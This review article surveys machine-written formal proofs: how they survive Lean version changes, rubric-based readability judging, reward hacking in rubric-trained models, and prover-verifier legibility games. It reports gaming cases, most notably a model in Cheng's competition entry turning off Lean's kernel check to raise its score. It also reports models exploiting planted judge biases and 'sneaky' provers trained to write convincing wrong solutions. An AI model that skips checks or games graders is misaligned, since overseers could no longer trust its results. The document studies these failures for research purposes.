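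Lu and colleagues also argue that their proofs should survive updates better because they depend on fewer lemmas. The number of dependencies fell in 51 percent of miniF2F proofs and 64 percent of PutnamBench proofs. Yet only the PutnamBench proofs became more brittle, so fewer dependencies can't be the main factor.

The test covers only self-contained competition proofs. Mathlib's maintainers care most about proofs from research projects, which depend on particular versions of Mathlib and of the project's own files and so can't simply be compiled in another version. The test also includes no human-written proofs. An appendix calls the originals human-written, but they are the Goedel-Prover-V2 proofs that ProofOptimizer shortened.

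The survival test also does not show whether the compatibility annotations help. Lu and colleagues tested those separately, by measuring how much they helped the system shorten PutnamBench proofs in older versions. With Gemini 3 Flash in Lean 4.16, the average reduction was 62.2 percent with compatible strategies only, 60.4 percent with all strategies and 60.6 percent with none. Across three versions and two models, using only compatible strategies shortened proofs the most in four of six comparisons. It did worse in version 4.14, for which few strategies had passed the strict rule. The gains are small, and the test covered only writing proofs for a known version, so it does not show whether the annotations help proofs survive unknown changes.

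### Optimizing against several versions at once

Lu and several coauthors also organized the Lean Refactor Arena, a competition held in autumn 2026. Its score averages three percentages: the cut in length, the cut in heartbeats, and the share of listed Lean versions in which the proof compiles. The competition lists several versions to find out whether a shortened proof is robust or "just tuned to one snapshot", according to its *Contributing* document.

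The best systems hardly had to give up compatibility to shorten proofs. The entry by Rao and colleagues greatly shortened the proofs, reduced the computation needed to check them by 83 percent, and passed all 67 checks in additional versions. The system in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, which won the track for open models, passed all 127 of its checks, including those in each proof's main version. The scoring encouraged compatibility. No problem lists more than four versions, so a proof that fails in one loses at least 8 points, while a proof that is already 80 percent shorter could gain less than 7 points from any further shortening.

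These results don't show that the proofs will work in the next release, because the entrants knew the versions and tested their candidates in them. The PutnamBench problems also list only versions 4.26 and 4.27, and the number of working Lean Refactor proofs had fallen only from 48 to 45 between those two. About a third of the tokens in Rao and colleagues' final proofs are lemma names. Their shortest PutnamBench proof went from 1,754 tokens to 27 by relying on one Mathlib theorem about families of intersecting sets. The new proof is simpler and probably easier to understand, but it will fail if Mathlib renames the theorem.

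Other ways of shortening a proof do not help the reader. In *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices*, Cheng (2026) describes an entry that shortens proofs by using the names Lean automatically gives to hypotheses instead of choosing names. Such a proof can pass in every listed version but break if Lean later changes how it picks names. Cheng says that several of the entry's easiest rewrites "change no proof idea at all".

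A model in Cheng's other entry found a more serious shortcut, an option that turns off Lean's kernel check. Using it on four problems raised the score from 86.24 to 87.13, and Cheng withdrew the entries that contained it. Rewarding speed thus created an incentive to skip the check that the reward relied on. Cheng recommends that the Arena inspect the axioms behind each proof, since a forbidden-word filter checks only the text.

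### Harmless edits in program verifiers

Programmers who verify software have a similar problem even when they never update anything. In a language such as Dafny, they write a program and a specification of what it should do. Dafny turns the specification into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches automatically for a proof or a counterexample. The solver relies on rules of thumb, so renaming a variable or reordering the assumptions can change how it searches. A proof that took two seconds may then run out of time.

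*Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool that measures this instability by making harmless changes to a solver's input and rerunning the solver, and applied it to 17,043 queries. A later paper, *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues), attributes 78 percent of the instability in existing query collections to irrelevant facts in the query, so removing those facts before the solver starts is a promising remedy. *Instability Track for SMT-COMP* (Shah, Zhou and colleagues) proposes adding stability to the annual solver competition.

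Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran the leading solvers Z3 and cvc5 on 60,000 reordered queries. They called a query unstable if its running times varied by at least as much as their average or, where some runs hit the time limit, if the solver succeeded on some orderings but not others. Depending on the solver and the source, 0 to 9 percent of randomly chosen queries were unstable, compared with 1 to 29 percent of hard ones. If Lean's automation behaves similarly, a proof with a step that barely finishes within the heartbeat limit is more likely to break under a new library version.

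Instability also depends on the design of the verifier. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports that in Verus, a verifier for Rust code, all 363 queries from one project were stable and only 5 of 1,472 from another were unstable.

Machine-written proofs have these problems too. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), which describes how to develop verified programs with Claude Code, warns that a program can fail to verify even when each of its parts verifies separately.

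Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, tested machine-written proofs about programs in Lean. They made 458 small edits to 185 short programs, and for each edit Lean proved that the program's behavior had not changed. They then checked whether the old proof still worked. A simplified version of one task looks like this:

```
def lastDigit (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n % 10

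theorem fragile (n : ℕ) : lastDigit n < 10 := by
  unfold lastDigit                       -- goal: n % 10 < 10
  omega

theorem sturdier (n : ℕ) : lastDigit n < 10 := by
  have h : lastDigit n = n % 10 := rfl   -- equal by definition
  omega
```

Suppose a programmer moves `n % 10` into a helper function that `lastDigit` calls. In the first proof, `unfold` now exposes only a call to the helper, which `omega` can't interpret, so the proof fails. The second proof still works because `rfl` unfolds as many definitions as necessary.

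Proofs with such an `rfl` line survived at least one edit of this kind in all six tasks where they occurred, compared with 6 of 31 tasks for other machine-written proofs. But when the edit swapped two operands or reversed a condition, the `rfl` proofs failed in all three tasks, while proofs that simplified the definition with `simp` survived in 17 of 19.

On tasks that had both a machine-written proof and one supplied with the benchmark, 59 to 63 percent of the edits left the machine-written proof working, depending on the model, compared with about 43 percent for the supplied proof. The supplied proofs were written only to confirm that the tasks were solvable, and nearly all of them begin with `unfold`, so the gap doesn't show that models write sturdier proofs than careful people do. The failures were also often easy to fix. When an edit had moved code into a helper, adding the helper's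 name to an existing tactic repaired 109 of 139 broken proofs.

Mandiga and Li also tested always picking the shortest of a model's valid proofs. The lead over the supplied proofs grew for two models and shrank for the third, so here too brevity had no consistent effect on brittleness.

When the same model wrote several valid proofs of a task, some edit broke one proof but not another in 54 to 71 percent of tasks. A developer could train a model on such pairs, since a program can find them and mark the proof that still works after the edit as better, without asking a person. Lean Refactor and the Arena entries use version checks to choose advice or discard candidates, but none of them trains a model on these pairs.

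## Proof-Refactor and the judging of readability by rubric

A program can pick the sturdier of two proofs but not the more readable one, because readability depends on the reader. Fu and colleagues don't try to reduce readability to one number, because they think scoring proofs by length rewards compression and counting lemmas rewards empty ones. Their system, Proof-Refactor, imitates the way people tidy a finished proof, and a language model grades the result against a written rubric.

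### A process in place of a metric

People who formalize mathematics often get a proof to compile first and reorganize it afterwards. They look for a piece of the argument that might be useful elsewhere, state it as a general lemma, prove it, and use it in the original proof. Proof-Refactor splits this work into four phases, each run in a fresh Claude Code session, with only the Lean file passed from one to the next.

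1. Extraction. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the proof and suggests fragments worth separating. A custom tactic, `extract`, turns each fragment into a temporary theorem and drops any variables the fragment doesn't use. If the fragment finishes a goal, the theorem states that goal. If it only changes goal G into goal H, the theorem says that H implies G.
2. Design. The agent groups similar fragments, searches Mathlib for related results, and asks Gemini to propose more general helper lemmas.
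3. Proving. The agent proves the helpers, usually with the old fragment as a guide.
4. Repair. The agent rewrites the original proof so that it cites the helpers, deletes the temporary theorems and adds comments.

In the explicit proof that s ∩ t = t ∩ s, extraction produces a temporary theorem for each of the two matching halves, and the design phase can then merge the two theorems into one helper.

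### Putnam 1968 B6 in four phases

Problem B6 of the 1968 Putnam asks for a proof that there is no sequence K₀, K₁, K₂, … of compact sets of rational numbers such that every compact set of rationals is contained in some Kₙ. Suppose such a sequence existed. A compact set of rationals misses some rational in every interval, so for each n there is a rational qₙ outside Kₙ and within 1/(n + 1) of 0. The set S of 0 and all the qₙ is compact, because the qₙ converge to 0. But S isn't contained in any Kₙ, since qₙ is in S and not in Kₙ.

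DeepSeek-V4-Pro's Lean proof of this is 86 lines long, and much of it shows from the definition that S is compact. In any collection of open sets that covers S, one set contains 0 and therefore every qₙ from some point on. The finitely many remaining points need only finitely many more sets.

The baseline in Fu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Code with a published refactoring command, moved this covering argument nearly unchanged into a helper lemma about exactly this set. The helper works only for rational numbers, the limit 0 and the distance 1/(n + 1). The main theorem became shorter, but the file still had 84 lines.

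Proof-Refactor built its two helpers from the choice of qₙ and from the estimate that later terms lie close to 0. In the design phase, the choice became a lemma saying that every nonempty open set of rationals contains a point outside any given compact set. The estimate became a lemma about any space with a notion of distance: if the nth term of a sequence is within 1/(n + 1) of x, the sequence converges to x. After proving both, the agent could use a Mathlib theorem which says that a convergent sequence together with its limit is compact. Two lines then replaced the whole covering argument:

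```
have hlim := tendsto_of_mem_ball_one_div_succ 0 q hq   -- the q n converge to 0
have hS := hlim.isCompact_insert_range                 -- so S is compact
```

The finished file has 52 lines, and its main proof follows the informal argument closely. It became shorter because someone stated a useful lemma, but neither a line count nor a lemma count measures whether a lemma is useful. A strict reviewer might still object that the convergence lemma is too narrow, since any distances that shrink to 0 would work as well as 1/(n + 1).

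A less flattering example in the paper is Putnam 1971 A2, which asks for all polynomials with P(0) = 0 and P(x² + 1) = P(x)² + 1. The answer is P(x) = x. Three of Proof-Refactor's four helpers concern the sequence 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, …, which this proof happens to use. They make the main proof easier to follow, but they seem unlikely to be reused in proofs of other theorems.

### The rubric and its scores

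The judge, a language model that can search Mathlib, receives the original proof and both refactored versions. It gives each version 1 to 5 points on fifteen metrics, three for each of five dimensions, and the overall score is their average. The judge doesn't score correctness, because all the files have passed Lean.

| Dimension | What earns points | What loses points |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | A main proof that reads like an outline | Complexity hidden in one huge helper |
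| Signature quality | Natural, general statements with few assumptions | Statements copied from one spot in the proof |
| Tactic quality | Named lemmas cited where they matter | Broad automation that hides the main idea |
| Reuse | Helpers that do real work | Unused helpers and mere wrappers |
| Human readability | A clear argument in Mathlib's style that is easy to repair | Ad hoc code |

Under the rubric, the judge should not reward shortness or the number of lemmas for its own sake. An automated tactic such as `omega` is acceptable if it settles a routine inequality, but a fault if it hides the main step.

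Fu and colleagues tested Proof-Refactor on 96 PutnamBench proofs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and on AxiomProver's 12 proofs from Putnam 2025. Both Proof-Refactor and the baseline ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Putnam 2025: baseline | Proof-Refactor | PutnamBench: baseline | Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 4.01 | 4.31 | 3.80 | 4.21 |
| Signature quality | 3.76 | 4.28 | 3.46 | 4.14 |
| Tactic quality | 4.04 | 4.22 | 3.97 | 4.19 |
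| Reuse | 4.00 | 4.29 | 3.84 | 4.24 |
| Human readability | 3.99 | 4.26 | 3.67 | 4.18 |
| Average | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Words cut | 8.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

On Putnam 2025, Proof-Refactor cut about half as much text as the baseline did and still scored higher on every dimension, so shorter length alone does not explain the judge's scores. On PutnamBench, it cut more text than the baseline did, so brevity may have helped its scores there.

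### How much weight the scores can bear

To check the judge, people used the same rubric to grade the two refactorings of each of 28 problems. They preferred the same version as the judge for 21 of the problems (75 percent). That is better than chance, but with so few problems the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 87 percent. The shared rubric is a bigger limitation. The agreement suggests that the model applies the rubric roughly as a person would, but it doesn't show whether a mathematician who had never seen the rubric would find the same proof easier to read.

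The rubric also suits the system it evaluates. Going by their definitions, nine of the fifteen metrics are about helper lemmas, which Proof-Refactor is designed to produce, and the largest gains are in the quality of the helpers' statements. The judge's instructions also label the two entries `benchmark_refactor` and `proof_refactor_pipeline`, so the judge could probably tell which one was the new method. Neutral labels would have been an easy precaution. Even so, the B6 proof looks like a real improvement.

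An average can also hide how a typical proof fared. In a test of how much Gemini's advice contributes, the full system improved the average score by 0.31 but lost 52.2 percent of its comparisons and won 39.1 percent. A few large gains could have outweighed many small losses. Fu and colleagues describe the comparisons as being with the original proofs, but the gains they list for each dimension are identical to the PutnamBench gains over the baseline, so it is unclear which version Proof-Refactor lost to. Without Gemini, the average score fell by 0.55. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single session can't handle Lean's error messages and the design of good lemmas at once.

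Caldwell's test of model judges is better evidence in one respect, because the Mathlib reviewers whose decisions he used had never seen his rubric. But his judges were so inconsistent that in one experiment the same comparison gave a p-value of 0.34 on one run and 0.006 on another. Given that noise, rubric scores seem good enough to compare two systems over a hundred proofs if the judge scores each proof several times, but a single score for one proof is much less reliable.

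### When a rubric score becomes the reward

Caldwell suggests using his judge's scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, though neither he nor Fu and colleagues trained a model this way. A training reward has to be more robust than an evaluation, because training keeps changing the model's output in whatever direction raises the score. The best evidence on the effects of this pressure comes from questions that no proof checker can settle.

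Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. One model graded the answers against a list of criteria during training, and three stronger models later checked its grades. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept rising while the stronger models' scores leveled off. Of the criteria that the grader had newly credited since the previous check, all three stronger models rejected 39 percent early in the medical run and 65 percent by the end. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

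The problem persisted with the better grader because the rubric itself left things out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts, but the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when they compared them without a rubric. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points and lowered conciseness by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. Mahmoud and colleagues note that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something and only 8.6 percent concerned errors or unwanted content. They consider this a plausible explanation rather than a proven cause.

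A judge's biases are another weakness. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see whether a model would find them. The reward was the judge's ordinary score, plus 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature such as certain words or self-praise. The model found and exploited the bias in six of eight runs, and its ordinary score then stalled or fell. In one run, training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7. Training without the bonus raised it to 33.3. The model found the bias faster when good answers already tended to have the rewarded feature.

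A correctness gate is necessary, and in Lean it would prevent some of this. *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, a benchmark of proof quality, normally compares the style of two solutions only when both are correct. When this rule was dropped for proofs in ordinary language, the ratings of the five most accurate models fell in 18 of 20 cases, because their proofs were now also compared with wrong ones that looked simple and elegant.

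The gate doesn't check comments, however. Well-organized proofs tend to have them, so if the judge is biased toward confident comments, a model would find that bias early. It might describe a narrow lemma as a general, reusable criterion and earn points for generality that the lemma lacks. A designer could delete all comments before judging, but then proofs would earn no credit for comments that help readers.

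Fu and colleagues' rubric should be more reliable than the medical ones because it penalizes wrappers, unused helpers and hidden ideas, but the judge still has to notice these faults. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, a third of the wrongly awarded credits were for criteria with several parts when the answer met only one. The same error could occur with signature quality, where top marks require statements to be natural, concise and reusable. A model could also learn to avoid the tactics that the rubric lists as suspicious, such as `simp_all`, and hide the same step behind `simp` with a long list of lemmas.

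Cost adds to the risk. Caldwell's best judge cost $1.39 per pair of proofs, about ten times as much as two open-weight judges that agreed with the reviewers around 70 percent of the time. Training may require scores for many thousands of attempts, so a developer has a strong reason to choose a cheaper judge, which is probably easier to fool.

One remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), removes a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the model never optimizes against the same criteria for long. It reports the best results from removing 30 to 50 percent. Another, *RubricArmor* (2026), tries to repair a rubric's defects before training begins. Neither has been shown to work on Lean proofs. It would be sensible to have mathematicians compare some of the proofs without the rubric throughout training, and to stop when their preferences no longer match the reward.

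### A profile of the authors' own style

In *IsaGraphLib*, Abdulaziz, Ammer and colleagues (2026) specified style without a rubric. They maintain a library of about 300,000 lines of verified graph algorithms in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and wrote more than 55 percent of those lines without AI. For the rest, they reviewed the models' plans, including the definitions. They could not feasibly read every machine-written proof, because the library's proofs are more than eight times as long as its definitions and specifications.

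They therefore computed statistics of two of their own developments, on depth-first and breadth-first search. They then prompted a model to restyle its working proofs about the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which finds largest matchings between two groups, until the proofs had similar statistics. One statistic is the share of proof steps that call `auto`, a general-purpose method that combines simplification with logical search.

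| | Depth-first | Breadth-first | Hopcroft–Karp, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to `auto`, share of all method calls | 61.2% | 50.7% | 10.7% | 40.2% |
| Lemmas with a single-step proof | 76.5% | 63.1% | 38.0% | 69.2% |
| Median length of a proof, in lines | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Named intermediate facts per lemma | 0.01 | 0.21 | 2.29 | 0.12 |
| Lemmas | 81 | 103 | 108 | 182 |
| of which template lemmas | 65 | 83 | 3 | 92 |
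| Lines of proof | 323 | 1,041 | 1,342 | 1,055 |
| Lines of definitions and statements | 355 | 552 | 472 | 917 |

A profile sets a target range, which is an advantage over a metric such as length. A model gains nothing by raising the share of `auto` to 100 percent, because that would take it as far from the profile as too little automation would.

But a model can also match a profile by changing what goes into the averages. Template lemmas are short, uniform facts that the library's method prescribes for every loop, and restyling raised their number from 3 to 92. About 126 of the 182 lemmas then had single-step proofs. In the extreme case where all 92 template lemmas were among them, only 34 of the other 90 had such proofs, or 38 percent, the same share as before. The template lemmas are useful, since they prepare facts that `auto` can use later, and lines of proof also fell by 21 percent.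 Still, much of the rise in single-step proofs from 38.0 to 69.2 percent probably comes from new easy lemmas and not from simpler proofs of the old ones. Abdulaziz and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics measure "conformity of form".

### Whose idea of a readable proof

Abdulaziz and colleagues wanted more single-step automation, but Fu and colleagues' rubric penalizes much of it. Under the rubric, a Lean file in which broad tactics close many of the helpers should get only 2 out of 5 for its tactics, and that description fits the Isabelle style fairly well. A model trained on the profile would learn to replace written steps with automation, while a model trained on the rubric would learn to put many of those steps back.

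The two groups disagree partly about where a reader should look for the argument. In the Isabelle library, a reader can follow it from the statements, which include separate lemmas for each path through a loop. One call to `auto` often confirms that a step holds, and a reader who trusts the checker can skip the proofs. Under the Lean rubric, statements should also be informative, but the proofs should explain something too. Both groups dislike long runs of named intermediate facts, which restyling almost eliminated from the Hopcroft–Karp proofs.

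Lean's users don't all agree either. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (Tan, 2026) describes a number theory library that Tan wrote entirely by hand. He calls a formal proof readable if it is no harder to understand than an informal one, and judges a tactic by the textbook phrase it corresponds to. The tactic `suffices` means "it suffices to prove", while `simp` and `grind` leave the details to the reader. Textbooks also do that, and Tan uses `grind` for a routine check of cases. In a machine-written proof, he objected to a line that stored a rewritten hypothesis under a new name, because using the tactic `rw` would have made it clear that nothing else was happening. Measuring a proof's length or its share of automation would not capture this complaint.

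Other developers describe the style they want in a prompt. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) instructs its proof-simplifying agent to write clear, general code that follows Mathlib's conventions and to search for "one-shot closers", single steps that finish a goal. Even a team aiming for Mathlib's standards, then, may want short, automated endings.

A readability rubric can implicitly favor one kind of reader. Under the heading of human readability, Fu and colleagues' rubric rewards a lemma for covering arbitrary types instead of only real numbers. A Mathlib maintainer would welcome the generality, but a student who has just learned calculus would probably find the lemma harder to read. A model trained on this rubric would learn the preferences of people who already know Mathlib, much as the Isabelle profile teaches the habits of the people who wrote two developments.

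*Not All Proofs Are Equal* starts from the idea that proofs should be clear and teach something that transfers to other problems, but it measures narrower qualities on 382 competition problems. To measure conciseness, a strong model shortens each written proof as far as it can without changing the argument, and the score depends on how much it could remove. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary. Other metrics cover the amount of calculation, the difficulty of the ideas and the variety of a model's approaches. The paper doesn't declare one style the best, so it doesn't treat high or low scores on these metrics as better. The one exception is adaptivity, the ability to write a correct proof with a requested technique, where a higher score is better.

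Asking a model for a particular style can make its answers less accurate. A mild request for brevity lowered the typical model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, and a strong request lowered it by 10.9, mostly because the models left out steps that needed proof. Lean would reject proofs with such gaps, so the system would prove fewer theorems unless it restyled proofs it had already found.

Restyling a proof after it is written also allows versions for different readers, as with the two editions of the Riemann proof by Sernau's team. A model that could restyle proofs on request could give a student the written steps and a library the short version. Its developers would need to train and test it with each kind of reader, because a single rubric score can't show whether it served both.

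## Prover–verifier games and training for legible solutions

A rubric records what a judge thinks of a proof. One can also test what readers can do with a solution, such as tell whether it is correct. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI built a training method around this test and called the quality it measures legibility. They ran the first large experiment on whether rewarding a model only for correct answers makes its solutions harder to check, and on what is lost by preventing this. The problems were school arithmetic with known answers, and the solutions were ordinary prose, so a program could mark the final answer but not the steps.

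### Correct answers that readers struggled to check

As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to produce correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

The researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, without scratch paper or a calculator. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. They also took longer. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

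Some of this drop could come from harder problems, because an accurate model makes its mistakes mainly on hard ones. But a second model, trained for legibility, also became more accurate, and readers judged its solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. So harder problems probably don't explain most of the drop.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

The second model learned through a game between a large prover, which writes solutions, and a small verifier, which scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The prover plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier believes, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong solutions that the verifier believes. Each round has two phases:

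1. The verifier trains on correct and wrong solutions from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains in both roles against this verifier.

The sneaky prover's successes then join the verifier's training data, so the same trick is less likely to work in the next round.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the problem is to find the age of Shawna's father. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the father is five times as old as Shawna, so the answer is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover reasoned correctly until the last step, where it wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and reached 75 with correct arithmetic. The second mistake is harder to spot because a reader has to compare the solution with the question. As the verifier learns to look for such mistakes, the helpful prover does best by writing solutions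 in which they would be easy to see.

The reward uses the verifier's scores after subtracting the average for the batch. Here is an invented batch of four solutions:

| Solution | Verifier score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky | Reward if helpful, with a correctness gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| B, wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| C, correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
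| D, wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A solution with an above-average verifier score gets that score as its reward if its correctness matches the prover's role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Every other solution gets −1. The helpful prover therefore loses more for C, a correct solution with a low verifier score, than for B, an incorrect solution with a high one. This is one way that training for legibility can reduce accuracy.

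The last column shows a reward that ranks every correct solution above every wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues tried it and got worse results, because the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the prover's two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize the style instead of finding errors. Even a very small classifier could tell the two roles apart throughout training. This result does not count against correctness gates in Lean, where the kernel finds the errors and no verifier has to learn from wrong proofs.

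### The legibility tax

By the end of the game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as easily as the starting model's. Its accuracy had also risen, but OpenAI reports that the gain was only half that from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as 60 percent correct with the game and 80 percent with correctness training alone, which would put the starting model near 40 percent. Kirchner and colleagues call the 20-point gap a legibility tax.

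The result depended on the size of the verifier. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father, for example, began with a long series of promises to define useful concepts and ended with "he paid a total of 385 dollars". With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues did not tune these runs carefully, so better settings might have helped. A designer who uses this method still has to choose how weak the intended reader is, and may need to choose differently for a stronger prover.

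Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated the legibility tax. Their prover worked out the answer in the same text it showed readers, so training it to write clearly may have interfered with its problem-solving. They suggest letting one model reason however it likes and training a second to turn the result into a readable solution. They also favor this approach for safety, because pressure on the reasoning itself could teach a model to hide its intentions.

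### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tested this suggestion with much smaller models. They trained a solver to give correct answers, froze it, and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. The translator had to keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong one in its sneaky role, which a small verifier tried to detect.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
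| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model, trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The legibility tax disappeared, but the design nearly guarantees this. The translator loses reward whenever it changes the solver's answer, and it kept the answer 99.8 percent of the time, so accuracy could hardly fall. It is still unclear whether the translations are legible. Kim and Lee observed that they became shorter and better structured, but did not test them with human readers. The ordinary game may also have done unusually badly here because its prover had to write a finished solution without reasoning first, as Kim and Lee acknowledge.

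A translator can also make a solver's mistakes more persuasive. In this experiment the solver was wrong 43 percent of the time, and the faithful translator had to present those answers too. To discourage persuasive wrong answers, Kim and Lee turned the bonus for a convincing solution into a penalty when the solver was wrong. But an unconvincing solution loses a flat 2 points, and their score normalization keeps the penalty for a convincing one below 2, so the translator still scores higher by making a wrong answer convincing. Restyled Lean proofs avoid this problem because Lean checks them again, but prose accounts of those proofs still have it.

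*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) goes further in separating explaining from solving. The model receives both the question and its solution and learns only to write a step-by-step explanation that connects them. It never has to find an answer, so all of its training can go into explaining. However, the explanations are used to train other models, and what teaches a model well may not suit a person.

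In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning about when events happened, and asked 100 people to rate the reasoning. Training on raw reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, but people found that reasoning the hardest to follow. They rated it 3.46 on a five-point scale for how well they could follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.54 for summaries of the same reasoning. Short, correct traces written by an algorithm scored 4.84 but were among the worst for training. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should produce the text for training and the text for people separately. The questions needed only one or two facts, so long reasoning may have bothered readers more than it would on a difficult proof.

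### Training that improved accuracy and legibility together

In other experiments, models learned to write solutions that were useful to a second model with no loss of accuracy, even though the same model solved the problems and wrote the solutions. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut each solution at a random point between 30 and 90 percent of the way through and had a smaller model continue it. The model that wrote the solution earned an extra reward if the smaller model reached the right answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four sets of mathematics problems.

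| Benchmark | Before training | Correctness reward only | With continuation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.0 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| AMC 2023, a US school contest | 46.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 |
| AIME 2024, a harder US contest | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 |

The extra reward probably helped because it also depends on correct answers. If the smaller model can finish a solution correctly, the part it received was probably sound, so the reward gives the writer some feedback on its intermediate steps. A verifier that only scores how convincing a solution is provides less of this information. Lee and colleagues did not test human readers, and a solution that gave away the answer early would also earn the reward, so their result is better evidence about accuracy than about clarity.

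In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured whether written reasoning contains enough to determine the answer. They deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked another model to supply it, once with the original question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

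They then trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. Sufficiency fell on 17 of them. On a task about transforming matrices, for example, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On the tasks where the reasoning ended up poorest, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so the reasoning often added little. Sufficiency reliably improved on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Training for correctness alone therefore doesn't always make reasoning worse. A model seems more likely to keep the steps in its reasoning when finding the answer requires them.

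Adding sufficiency to the reward increased sufficiency without reducing accuracy. A model could cheat this measure by copying the question into its reasoning, but sufficiency also rose on a stricter version that removed restatements of the question. On eight of the worst tasks, showing the model 64 worked explanations before the main training improved its accuracy and reasoning. The model may not have known how to write a useful explanation for those tasks.

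Comparisons of finished models suggest that accuracy and legibility are still in tension in practice. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave partial solutions from 12 open models to two much weaker ones. Solutions from more accurate models tended to help the weaker models less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81 percent, but came eleventh for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking, among the most accurate at 70 percent, came first, so a strong model can write solutions that weaker ones can use. The 12 models differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that accuracy itself makes solutions less helpful.

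They also found that longer solutions tended to help the weak models more, so a reward for brevity could work against legibility. When all 12 models had solved a problem, the scores from three existing reward models were almost unrelated to how much each solution helped, so developers probably can't rely on an ordinary reward model to score legible solutions higher.

### R1-Zero and a reward for using one language

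*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a much larger model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained on mathematics, coding and logic problems. The only rewards were for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. The model's accuracy on the AIME contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution.

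Later work suggests how a model could pick up this habit without anyone rewarding it. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) followed a small model through similar training on English problems and found that language mixing rose from 25 to 100 percent. When the model attempted the same problem several times, the attempts that mixed languages scored better on average than those that used one. The training method reinforces above-average attempts, so it reinforced mixing too. It would do so even if mixing did not cause the better scores.

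Other studies fit the idea that mixing languages is sometimes useful. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that models mix languages mostly in their reasoning, seldom in their final answers, and more often on harder problems. *x1* (2026) compared a multilingual model with the one it was built from. On a set of contest problems, the net gain was 0.85 percent where mixing had increased and 0.11 percent where it had decreased. The difference is small and the evidence is only correlational, but it suggests that forcing a model to use one language could slightly reduce its accuracy.

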